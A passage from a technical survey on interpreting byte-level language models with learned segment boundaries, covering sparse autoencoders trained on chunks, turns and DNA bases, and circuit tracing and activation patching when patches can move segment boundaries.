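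Size and training narrow the gap. Among the 24-layer models trained only on CUTE-style tasks, the best hierarchy scored 96.3 percent and the flat model 97.5. The flat model's advantage was larger when such tasks made up only 1 percent of the data. Edman and Fraser's hierarchies split text at spaces, so the results may not hold for models that learn their boundaries. An H-Net that puts extra boundaries inside difficult words would give its main network more steps within those words, which might help.

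A model can get better at spelling without holding more of a word's content. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B into a flat byte model by deleting all but the single-byte tokens and training it further. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning first, its accuracy at swapping Chinese characters rose from 13.0 to 50.5 percent on one test, but its accuracy at choosing which of four characters sounds like a given one fell from 96.5 to 57.5 percent. The original model usually has a token for each character, to which it can attach the pronunciation, while the byte model has to reach the same knowledge from three separate bytes.

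Midway through training, Zhang and colleagues asked the converted model for the Chinese equivalents of 12 English technical terms, and it got none right. When they asked about the terms in Chinese, with the English in brackets, it answered all 12. The knowledge was still in the layers, but the model had not yet relearned how to reach it from Chinese bytes. After more training on encyclopedia text, it translated all 12 terms correctly.

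## Sparse autoencoders for units longer than a token

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so unlike probes, they can find properties that researchers haven't thought to look for. This makes them attractive for models whose units nobody has yet described. But the standard SAE depends on tokens more than is obvious from its formula, and nobody appears to have published one trained on the Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net or Bolmo. The closest evidence comes from SAEs for longer spans of an ordinary model's activations, and from a genome model that reads DNA one letter at a time.

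### What a standard SAE takes from the token

A standard SAE produces one sparse code, or list of feature strengths, for every token position. Its training loss is an average over positions, so a comma counts as much as a surname. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by devoting features to common tokens.

*Tokenized SAEs* shows how strong this pull is in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1.4B. It compares the activation at the end of a longer text with the activation for a prompt containing only the last token, and finds the two strongly similar at every depth. Much of what an SAE has to reconstruct is therefore the identity of the current token, which the researcher already knows.

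Their remedy is a lookup table $T$ with one learned vector for each item in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{h} = D(z) + T[\text{token}],$$

so the features only have to account for what the token's identity doesn't explain. At layer 12 of Pythia, the table cut the prediction loss that reconstruction adds from 0.076 to 0.045. The researchers also scored 20 features per SAE for complexity, from 1 for a single-token detector to 5 for deep meaning, and the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one common type of SAE. Twenty features is a small sample, and the new SAEs usually had more features that were never active.

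This method can't be applied directly to a model without a vocabulary, because learned segments provide no fixed list to make a table from. Even for GPT-2, whose table has about 50,000 entries, the table triples the size of the SAE. A table of the 256 byte values would be small but nearly useless for some models. In an H-Net that cuts at spaces, almost every unit is the encoder's vector at a space, so they would nearly all get the same table entry.

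A researcher could instead run each segment alone through the model and subtract the resulting activation. They would have to keep the boundaries fixed, since the model might divide the segment differently without its context.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept one code per token and changed the loss. They argue that topics persist from one token to the next while grammar changes quickly, so some features should change slowly. Let $u_t$ be the strengths of a chosen fifth of the features at token $t$. The main part of the extra loss is

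$$-\log\frac{\exp s(u_t,\,u_{t-1})}{\sum_{j}\exp s(u_t,\,u^{(j)}_{t-1})},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $j$ runs over all the token pairs in the training batch. The loss is low when the code at a token resembles the code at the previous token more than it resembles codes from other texts. On Gemma2-2b, probes on these SAEs identified the subject of an exam question much better than probes on other SAEs, and were about as good at parts of speech.

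When a model learns its own segments, neighbouring units are less reliably similar in meaning, because they might be one byte apart or twenty. Models such as SOMBRERO also tend to place boundaries where the text becomes hard to predict, which may be where the subject changes. The temporal loss would then make the codes for neighbouring units more similar when they ought to differ.

### Averaging over a whole turn

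An SAE can also be trained on fewer, longer units. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an otherwise standard SAE on the averages. They compared averaging to a low-pass filter because it keeps what persists across the turn and removes what varies from token to token.

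In one conversation, a model had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-level SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the token-level SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the error. Der and colleagues chose this example for its contrast. In their larger tests, token-level features were better at picking out the right text from ten candidates (95.0 percent correct, compared with 73.9), since rare words identify a text well. But the turn-level list was judged the more complete description of a text in 87.9 percent of comparisons.

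A language model judged those comparisons, and its verdicts were sensitive to how it was set up. Three of the four judging set-ups that Der and colleagues tried favoured the turn-level features. In a separate check, however, the win rate fell to 49.1 percent when they supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format.

Their measurements of reconstruction error are more directly useful for learned segments. The error in the table is the squared error divided by the squared size of the activations, so an SAE that always output zeros would score 1.

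| SAE trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Both, with half the features reserved for averages | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-level SAE does worse on single tokens than an SAE that outputs nothing. An SAE's performance evidently depends on the kind of item it was trained on, even when the vectors come from the same layer and have the same width. Changing the Byte Latent Transformer's entropy threshold changes its units, so if an SAE was trained at one threshold, its error should be measured again before it is used at another. The combined dictionary in the last row would be hard to reproduce in H-Net because H-Net's byte vectors and units have different widths.

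### Chunk-level SAEs

*Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, extends averaging to ordinary text and also changes what the SAE has to predict. The researchers took pairs of adjacent chunks, $A$ and $B$, from the same document. Each chunk was 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens long. They ran the language model on each chunk separately, so that the activations for $A$ contain nothing from $B$, and averaged them:

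$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{t=1}^{L_A} h_t^A.$$

With $E$ and $D$ for the SAE's encoder and decoder, and leaving out a scaling constant and a small term that revives unused features, Mean-Chunk minimises

$$\lVert D(E(\mu_A)) - \mu_A \rVert^2,$$

averaged over chunks. This is the same idea as the turn-level SAE. The average still contains traces of wording and formatting, and the SAE gains by reconstructing them too.

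Cross-Chunk removes that incentive by making each chunk's code predict the other chunk's average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert D(E(\mu_A)) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert D(E(\mu_B)) - \mu_A \rVert^2\bigr).$$

If two passages describe the same volcanic eruption in different words, a feature for volcanoes helps with this prediction, but a feature for one passage's phrasing doesn't. Neighbouring chunks have enough in common that a dense network with no limit on active features could explain 68 percent of the variation in the neighbour's average.

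Joint-Chunk combines the two targets:

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left(\frac{\lVert D_{\text{self}}(z_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert D_{\text{partner}}(z_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right), \qquad z_A = E(\mu_A).$$

The self decoder uses all the features and the partner decoder uses only the first half, so the first half has to serve both decoders. Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the average target, which puts the two terms on the same scale. With $\alpha = 0.25$, as in the main experiments, reconstruction has a weight of 80 percent and prediction of the neighbour 20 percent.

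The researchers trained all three versions on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with a standard token-level SAE and a temporal one. Every SAE had 65,536 features and an average budget of 128 active features per code, and all were trained on the same one billion tokens of text. Chunks were 198 tokens long on average, so the chunk-level SAEs trained on only about five million averaged activations, while the token-level SAEs trained on a billion individual ones.

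| Test, in percent | Token-level SAE | Chunk-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a high-level meaning | 17.2 (standard) | 34.8 (Mean-Chunk) |
| Finding a passage from the same document | 64.1 (temporal) | 77.0 (Cross-Chunk) |
| Detecting backtracking without cue words | under 5 (both) | 66 (Mean-Chunk) |

For the first row, a language model evaluated each feature using ten passages that strongly activated it. The feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a concept and no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain the pattern. With 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE, the doubling is well beyond sampling error. Nearly two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed.

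The retrieval test measured whether the SAE's codes for one chunk ranked another chunk from the same document among the top five of 749 candidates. It was well controlled, since the candidates had the same length as the correct chunk and the two related chunks shared few words. But Cross-Chunk's training objective, predicting one chunk of a document from another, is close to the test itself, which makes the result less surprising. The result confirms that the objective works and is weaker evidence that the features are better for other purposes.

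The backtracking test has the largest gap and the most complicated design. Backtracking means revising a plan after an obstacle, which writers often signal with words such as "wait". The researchers chose one feature per SAE using separate examples and set its cutoff so that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents would trigger it. A language model then rewrote 100 passages to keep the backtracking but remove the cue words. The token-level SAEs detected backtracking in under 5 percent of the rewritten passages, so their features did no better than the allowed false-alarm rate.

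The rewrites also removed words that had activated the two token-level features, but there was no matching step for Mean-Chunk's feature. The paper acknowledges that this test was built around the baselines. The test shows that the chosen token-level features depended on a few words, but not how Mean-Chunk would do if someone searched for any words its feature depended on and removed them. On the unaltered passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, the temporal SAE had the best recall.

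The scoring method also affects the results. Pooling the standard SAE's codes over 128-token chunks, without retraining it, lowered its detection of unaltered backtracking passages by 31 points and raised its rejection of passages with the cue words but no backtracking by 24 points.

### An average that no layer reads

The researcher's code computes $\mu_A$, but Qwen3.5 itself never uses it. A direction with a strength of 10 at one token and zero at the other 199 has an average strength of 0.05, and strengths of 3 and −3 at two tokens cancel out. A chunk-level feature can therefore show that a passage involves backtracking, but not where the model represented it or whether any later layer used it.

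Experiments that change the activations answer part of this objection. In *Beyond Token Scale*, adding a feature's direction at every position steered the model's text toward the feature's description, and Mean-Chunk did best. But each feature's score was its highest across several steering strengths, which inflates the scores of all the SAEs. Der and colleagues predicted how strongly one feature would influence another, then checked the predictions by adding the feature's direction throughout a turn. The predictions correlated substantially with the measured effects, though less for turn-level features than for token-level ones. These tests show that adding the directions throughout a text or turn affects the model, but they don't show that the model computes with the average.

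This objection doesn't apply to SAEs on learned units. A unit in H-Net or the Byte Latent Transformer is one vector that the main network processes, so an SAE trained on units would be a standard SAE on a shorter sequence. For the same reason, the successes of chunk-level SAEs are poor evidence of how well such an SAE would work. The researchers sampled their spans at preset lengths rather than at boundaries the model learned. Even the shortest span, 32 tokens, covers roughly 150 bytes of English, about thirty times as much text as a typical one-stage H-Net unit.

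### Evo 2: long features from single letters

SAEs can also find features for long stretches of input without using a longer unit. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, present a model that reads DNA one base at a time and has no boundary module. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes the SAE that the company trained with them on layer 26 of the 32-layer version. This SAE produces a separate code for every base.

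Many of its features nonetheless stay active along most of a biological element, such as a protein-coding gene, a stretch that codes for a particular protein fold, a tRNA gene, or a prophage (viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome). A tRNA gene is around 75 bases long, and a prophage can be tens of thousands. Each of these features still has a separate strength at every base.

This weakens the case that an SAE must be given a long span to learn a high-level feature. The difference from text may be due to vocabulary size. DNA has four common letters, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE on DNA needs very few features to record the current letter. An SAE on bytes would fall in between, and might use its features for frequent strings such as " the" instead. Goodfire similarly suggests that the most interesting features appeared so late in the network because the model may need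 fewer layers at the end to choose among so few possible outputs.

A feature can still be less reliable than its label suggests. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tests Evo 2's prophage feature on many genomes. The feature was cleanly active in the prophages of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural classifier built on Evo 2. That is good for a feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but readers shown only a few well-chosen pictures could easily miss the variation between genomes.

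Scoring such features requires deciding what counts as one example. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports on a smaller model that also takes single bases as input. The researchers labeled each base in an annotated binding site separately, so a 20-base site counts twice as much as a 10-base site. They counted a feature as active above a strength of 0.15.

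*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) instead averaged each Evo 2 feature over an entire region. It computed the codes and then averaged them, whereas a chunk-level SAE averages the activations before encoding. A feature that is strong at five bases out of a thousand leaves a small trace in the averaged codes, but would probably be missing if the activations were averaged first. The paper selected and displayed features on the same data, so it treats the matches only as candidates.

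dnaHNet offers a way to test whether learned segments help. A researcher could train one SAE on its units and another on the single-base StripedHyena2 model that Shah and colleagues used for comparison, then score both against the same annotated genomes. If the SAE on units matched genes and promoters better with the same number of active features per base, the learned segments would have made the model easier to interpret.

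### Weighting by unit or by byte

Anyone who trains an SAE on learned units has to decide how much each unit counts. Let $e_j$ be the reconstruction error for unit $j$ and $n_j$ the number of bytes in its segment. The two obvious losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unit}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{byte}} = \frac{\sum_j n_j e_j}{\sum_j n_j},$$

where $M$ is the number of units. The choice can reverse which SAE looks better. The Byte Latent Transformer splits "George R.R. Martin" into "G" and a second segment of 17 bytes. The table gives invented errors for two SAEs on these two units.

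| | Error on "G" | Error on the other 17 bytes | Average by unit | Average by byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| SAE 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

SAE 2 is better when weighted by unit, and SAE 1 is better when weighted by byte. Weighting by unit suits a study of the main network, which uses the same amount of computation on "G" as on the rest of the name. Weighting by byte suits a study of how well the features cover the text, but it gives most of the weight to long segments, which are long because they were easy to predict.

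Chunk-level SAEs already involve this choice of how to weight units of different lengths. Each chunk contributes one loss term regardless of its length, and the five lengths are about equally common. The 32-token and 512-token chunks therefore each account for about a fifth of the loss terms, although the former contain only 3 percent of the tokens and the latter contain 52 percent.

A more informative check is to replace the units in the main network with their reconstructions and measure how much the model's error rises in bits per byte. This avoids both weightings, since units that matter more for prediction automatically count for more. In a one-stage H-Net, the replacement doesn't move the boundaries for a given text because they are already set by this point.

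The number of active features allowed per byte also depends on segment length. A budget of 128 features per unit comes to about 27 per byte at H-Net's 4.8 bytes per unit, but about 21 if units average 6 bytes. Two SAEs with the same budget per unit may use different numbers of features for the same sentence. Reporting active features per byte would make their budgets comparable.

### Features that record length

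Some features of an SAE trained on units will probably track how long each unit is. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, give an example from an ordinary model's reasoning. They split written solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks. One language model compresses each step into a sparse code, and another rewrites the step from the code and the preceding text.

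On a set of school mathematics problems, a probe on these codes predicted step length with an error of 2.10, compared with 25.79 for combined token-level codes and 28.04 for a simple baseline. The code has to help the second model reproduce the step, including where it ends, so it makes sense that length is easy to read from it. Yang and colleagues train on the text of the step rather than on an activation, so a standard SAE on units might not encode length this precisely.

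The way a model forms its units can also make their representations depend on length, as when the Byte Latent Transformer takes a maximum over bytes. Averaging has a similar effect, because differences between tokens cancel more completely in a long chunk.

Suppose the ten segments that activate a feature most strongly are all names. If names usually form long segments in that model, the feature might respond only to length. A researcher can check by comparing its activation on long segments that aren't names and short segments that are. The Byte Latent Transformer allows a better test, because changing its entropy threshold can split the same name into shorter segments. A feature for names should remain active on at least one of the pieces, while a feature for length should weaken.

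H-Net also smooths the main network's outputs, mixing earlier ones into each new one. A feature that was strong at one unit can then appear at the next even if the main network didn't produce it there. The features of an SAE trained after smoothing might seem persistent for this reason alone, so it would be worth training another SAE on the outputs before smoothing.

### Which bytes to highlight

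Researchers usually name a feature using example texts with the active tokens shown in colour. A turn-level feature has one strength for the whole turn, so Der and colleagues coloured every token in the turn equally. They note that the language model that wrote the descriptions was therefore given different evidence for the two kinds of SAE.

With learned segments, highlighting the segment where a feature is active can mislead the reader. In an H-Net that divides "a zebra ran" at the spaces, the first unit that reflects all of "zebra" belongs to the segment " ran". If a feature for animals is active at that unit, the display highlights " ran", and the reader may conclude that the feature is about movement. Highlighting the bytes read since the previous boundary would mark "zebra" and the space after it. In the Byte Latent Transformer, each unit covers its own segment, so highlighting the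 segment is correct.

It would help to use a different colour for the bytes that a unit's output is used to predict, because a feature may concern what comes next. The display should also show the boundaries. For automatic descriptions, it should include examples where the feature is inactive, with segments about as long as those in the active examples. Otherwise a description such as "long technical terms" could score well just by separating long segments from short ones.

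### How far to trust the features

A dictionary of features is only useful if training it again would give roughly the same one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares individual features of SAEs trained on different amounts of data with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction error came close to the reference much earlier, so a low error does not guarantee that the features are stable.

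Collecting the same number of examples takes more text with learned units. At 4.8 bytes per unit, 500 million units require 2.4 billion bytes. Ghosh and colleagues' result also raises a question about chunk-level SAEs, which had only about five million averages to learn from. Averages may well be easier to learn from than single tokens, and the models and dictionary sizes differ, so the 2 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to chunk-level SAEs. But the confidence intervals in *Beyond Token Scale* describe variation between test examples or features, not between training runs.

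The standard benchmarks may be too noisy to measure small differences between SAEs reliably. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used suite, and found that two should not be used. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training. The other four could be noisy too, especially for comparisons between close variants of one design. On several measures, a different one of four variants scored best under each of three random training seeds.

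The gaps between chunk-level and token-level SAEs are much larger than the differences between those variants, so Chanin's findings are more of a warning for future work on learned units. For example, changing from unit weighting to byte weighting might shift a benchmark score by a point or two. Training each version with several seeds, and naming only the features that reappear, would show whether a shift that small is meaningful.

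## Tracing circuits when positions do not line up

A dictionary of features describes what an activation contains, but not which components produced it or which ones use it. Circuit tracing looks for those components by patching connections and scoring the effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) notes that researchers can compute the scores for a single pair of prompts or average them over many variants of a task. They usually want the average, since a connection may matter in one prompt only because of its wording. But averaging requires a rule for matching the connections in one prompt to those in another.

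### What position-blind scores miss

Most automatic methods avoid the matching problem by giving each connection one score for the whole prompt. They add up the connection's effects across all token positions, then keep or drop it at every position. Haklay and colleagues describe two errors this causes.

The first is cancellation. Suppose connection A has an effect of 6 at the subject's name, −5 at the verb and 0 at three other positions. Its total is 1, so it looks unimportant. The second is overestimation. If connection B has an effect of 1 at all five positions, its total is 5, and it ranks above A even though it never does much anywhere. (These numbers are invented.)

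Haklay and colleagues tested how much the ranking of connections in GPT-2 small depends on how effects are combined across positions, using a task about people's names. When they added up absolute effects, which cannot cancel, instead of signed ones, 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of connections changed. When they compared total absolute effects with each connection's largest effect at any one position, 17.5 percent changed. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed less than 4 percent, so both differences are well above the noise. The problem is still moderate, because most of the top connections stayed the same in each comparison.

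### Matching spans by role

The remedy is to score each connection separately at each position. Patching them one by one would take too long, since the names task gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 connections and Llama-3-8B about 26 million. Haklay and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x),$$

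where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on a counterfactual prompt, and the gradient gives the rate at which the score $M$ changes with the input to $v$. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all components.

This formula covers only connections within one position. Attention also carries information between positions, through a query at the later position and a key and a value at the earlier one. For each of these three vectors, the method swaps in the counterfactual vector, recomputes the attention head's output exactly, and multiplies the resulting change by the gradient at that output.

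Averaging these scores over prompts of different lengths requires a schema, an ordered list of roles that together cover the whole prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" has the role of subject. In another prompt, "Black Plague" has that role, although it takes more tokens. The score of a connection between two roles is

$$\text{score}(r \to s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{c\,\in\,C_i} g(c),$$

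where $r$ and $s$ are the components at the two roles, $N$ is the number of prompts, and $C_i$ contains every token-level connection in prompt $i$ that links those components across the two spans. If the connection from "war" to the last token scores 0.6, and those from the two words of "Black Plague" score 0.2 and 0.5, the average is (0.6 + 0.7) / 2, or 0.65. The inner sum keeps its signs, so effects can still cancel within a long span. A schema limits the two errors to single spans but doesn't eliminate them.

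A greedy search then builds the circuit backwards from the final output. At each step, it adds the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Finally, it removes anything with no path from the input.

People can write schemas by hand, but Haklay and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. Claude drafted a schema from each of three groups of five prompts and merged the drafts. It then labelled every prompt, and a program checked that each token belonged to exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order. In some versions, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the studied model's answer, as measured by that model's gradients.

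A person agreed with 81.5 to 100 percent of the labels, depending on the task. These figures come from the best of three attempts at each schema. In the worst attempt, fewer than half of the labelled prompts passed the automatic check.

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and 500 more for evaluating it:

- In the names task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
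- In the years task, it gives a war an end date later than its start date.
- In a gender-bias task, it decides whether "she" refers to a doctor or a nurse, on prompts where it wrongly follows the stereotype.

The main measure was how often the circuit alone predicted the same next token as the full model. Circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes on all three tasks, and on the years task they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this advantage comes from how connections are counted, because a position-blind circuit has to include a connection at every position to use it at one. The extra connections make the circuit harder to read, but its components may still be the right ones.

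Automatic schemas did about as well as handwritten ones when the model that wrote them had the mask. Without the mask, the schema for the years task put all four digits of the start year in one span, and small circuits performed worse. The schema written with the mask separated the century from the last two digits, as the handwritten one did. The best spans apparently depend on how the studied model computes its answer as well as on grammar.

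A schema also requires the roles to appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had to split the names task in two because the person who receives the drink comes first in some prompts and second in others.

### When a patch moves a boundary

All of this assumes that each prompt has a fixed list of positions, even if the lists differ in length. That assumption fails when the model learns where to place the boundaries between units.

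Researchers already take great care to keep positions aligned in ordinary models. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions, some with a name or comment that contradicts the code. They made sure that every change took the same number of tokens in all four models they studied, so that later tokens stayed aligned.

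The equivalent precaution for H-Net would be to match the number of bytes, but that keeps positions aligned only in the byte-level parts of the network. The prompts "The Louvre is in " and "The Uffizi is in " both have 17 bytes, including the final space. Suppose an H-Net starts a segment at the first byte, at each space, and at the second "f" of the less familiar "Uffizi". The main network then receives five units for the Louvre prompt and six for the Uffizi prompt. The fourth unit is the vector at the space after "is" in the Louvre run, but at the space after "Uffizi" in the other.

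Keeping only prompt pairs with identical boundaries would discard the cases where segmentation matters most, and it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the patch itself can move a boundary. If a researcher copies the encoder's vectors for "Louvre" and the following space into the Uffizi run, H-Net computes its boundary scores from the copied vectors, and the boundary at the second "f" may disappear.

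A patch can also create a boundary that neither original run had. Hwang and colleagues designed H-Net to place boundaries where neighbouring vectors differ. At the end of the copied stretch, a vector from one run sits next to a vector from the other, and they may differ more than neighbours normally do. This would be most likely when the patch covers a single byte, which has a mismatched neighbour on each side. SOMBRERO, the variant built by Neitemeier and colleagues, scores each byte from its own vector alone, so mismatched neighbours wouldn't affect its boundaries in this way.

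In the Byte Latent Transformer, the separate small model described by Kallini and colleagues sets the boundaries from the text. Patching the large model can't move the boundaries within the prompt, although changing the words can. Patches in the main network of a one-stage H-Net can't move them either, because that network runs after the boundary module has finished. In a two-stage H-Net, a patch after the first boundary module can still change the second list of units.

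These consequences follow from the published architectures. Nobody seems to have measured how often a patch in a trained H-Net moves a boundary. Measuring this would be an easy and useful first experiment.

### Three ways to run the patch

Causal mediation analysis can separate the effects by measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In ordinary circuit work, the patched component is the mediator, and its "indirect effect" is the result of the patch. Here, the patch is the cause and the segmentation is the mediator, so the indirect effect is the part of the patch's effect that passes through the segment boundaries.

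Let $S(a, b)$ be the model's score with activations $a$ and boundaries $b$. Each is 0 if it comes from the unpatched corrupted run and 1 if it comes from the run after the patch. A researcher can then make three comparisons.

| Intervention | Effect | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the boundaries fixed | $S(1,0) - S(0,0)$ | What does the copied content do if the units stay where they were? |
| Let the boundaries move | $S(1,1) - S(0,0)$ | What does the patch do when the model runs normally? |
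| Change only the boundaries | $S(0,1) - S(0,0)$ | What does the new segmentation do to the old content? |

The first comparison is the closest to ordinary patching, because the grid keeps its shape. To run it on H-Net, the researcher would record the boundaries of the corrupted run and impose them on the patched one. The third comparison imposes the patched run's boundaries on the unpatched activations. H-Net has an encoder vector at every byte, so it can form a unit wherever the researcher puts a boundary.

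H-Net uses boundary scores to blend each unit's output with earlier outputs, so a patch can change the blend without moving any boundary. If a researcher forces a boundary at a byte with a score of 0.3, earlier outputs make up 70 percent of the blend, but they never make up more than 50 percent at a boundary the model chose itself. It seems best to treat the scores as part of the segmentation and copy them along with the boundaries. Otherwise, the third intervention would put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

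### An example where the effects don't add up

A byte-level model has no single logit for "Paris" or "Florence", so we can score the patch that copies the Louvre vectors into the Uffizi run by the log-probability of "P" as the next byte minus that of "F". The final space matters because, as Neitemeier and colleagues explain for this kind of model, a unit that starts at a space first affects the prediction of the letter after it.

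All the scores below are invented.

| | Uffizi boundaries (six units) | Boundaries after the patch (five units) |
|---|---|---|
| Uffizi activations | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Louvre activations copied in | +1.0 | +3.0 |

With the boundaries fixed, the patch raises the score from −2.0 to +1.0, an effect of 3.0. Changing only the boundaries lowers it to −3.0, an effect of −1.0. One might expect the two changes together to have an effect of 2.0, but with moving boundaries the score rises to +3.0, an effect of 5.0. The missing 3.0 is the interaction:

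$$S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0) = 3.0 - 1.0 + 3.0 - 2.0 = 3.0.$$

Such numbers could arise if an attention head in the main network attends to the museum's name. With six units, the head would divide its attention between a unit computed from only part of the name and one computed from all of it. With five, it would attend only to the unit computed from the full name. Removing the extra boundary would therefore make either name easier to read, which favours Florence when the name is Uffizi and Paris when it is Louvre. The boundary's effect would thus depend on the content around it.

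The choice of intervention can change the conclusion. If the clean Louvre run scores +4.0, the recovery fraction is 50 percent with fixed boundaries and 83 percent with moving ones. The share due to segmentation is also ambiguous, because moving the boundaries adds 2.0 if the researcher has already copied the content but subtracts 1.0 if not. Reporting all four scores avoids an arbitrary choice between these answers.

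The boundary-only result needs a control too, since almost any unusual segmentation might disturb the model. The researcher could remove a boundary elsewhere in the prompt, so that it still has five units, and compare the effects.

### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have run all three interventions on a byte-segment model. But researchers have changed only the segmentation in ordinary models by feeding them unusual token sequences that spell the same text.

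Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, randomly changed the token boundaries of whole prompts in 27 languages. Compared with the usual tokenization, performance fell by an average of 23.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the prompts into single characters lowered performance more, by 41 percent for Llama. Performance fell comparatively little in English, so the effect of changing only token boundaries in English may be a poor guide to the effect in other languages.

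These experiments show that segmentation can matter a lot even when the text is identical. We can't use them to estimate the size of the effect in H-Net, because the tokenized models had almost never seen such sequences in training, and a random retokenization changes far more boundaries than a typical patch would.

The choice of score also matters. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), both base and instruction-tuned models picked up the meaning of unusually tokenized text, but only the instruction-tuned models continued it fluently. A boundary change could likewise alter the output without changing the units' content, so a probe on the units and a score on the next byte might give different results.

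*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) defines the effect of having a subword in the vocabulary by comparing a trained model with the model that would have resulted from training with a tokenizer without that subword. This effect includes everything the model would have learned differently, whereas forcing new boundaries on a trained H-Net measures only how its existing weights respond.

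The closest test of an interaction comes from *Zonkey* (Rozental, 2026), which describes a small model that learns boundaries, groups characters into units and compresses each unit into a vector. The units overlap. Each vector also reflects the text after its unit, but with much less weight, which depends on the boundary scores.

When Rozental replaced the text after each unit but kept every boundary value the same, the unit's vector turned by a median of 55 degrees. Two randomly chosen vectors are 73 degrees apart on average. Hiding the following text from attention, as a completely certain boundary would, turned the vector by 53 degrees. Once that text was hidden, replacing it turned the vector by only 1.6 degrees. The effect of the following text's content therefore depends almost entirely on the boundary values.

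Some interaction was inevitable because the network reads the text that follows a unit. The 55 degrees is more surprising, because the trained boundaries had already reduced the following text to a few hundred-thousandths of its normal weight. It would be badly wrong to assume that a confident boundary isolates a unit in this model. The figures don't carry over to H-Net, which reads only from left to right and has no such overlap. They also describe the unit's vector, not the model's output, and the unit's own text still decoded correctly in 99.7 percent of the altered cases.

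### Gradients at a hard threshold

Circuit discovery at scale depends on attribution patching, the gradient shortcut behind the connection scores above. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient instead of running the model again. With $\delta$ for the change in activation $a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the true effect is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

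and attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right.

The omitted terms can be large even in ordinary models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the shortcut with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2, one attention head known to detect repeated names ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by the shortcut.

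Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, rather than from the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang therefore add the second term, which needs one more backward pass. For large changes, they also split the patch into several small steps. With five steps, the error on the names task in GPT-2 fell from 18 to 3 percent. The correction helped much less with factual recall, where the error stayed above 30 percent in every model they tested.

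They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A high score means a component needs correction or a real patch.

These corrections rely on the score changing smoothly along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$, but H-Net's boundary decision changes abruptly. Suppose the boundary score at the second "f" of "Uffizi" is 0.62 before the patch and 0.35 after it. Somewhere along the path it drops below 0.5, the unit disappears, and the output jumps. The gradient at 0.62 doesn't reflect this jump, because a tiny change in the boundary score there leaves the boundary in place.

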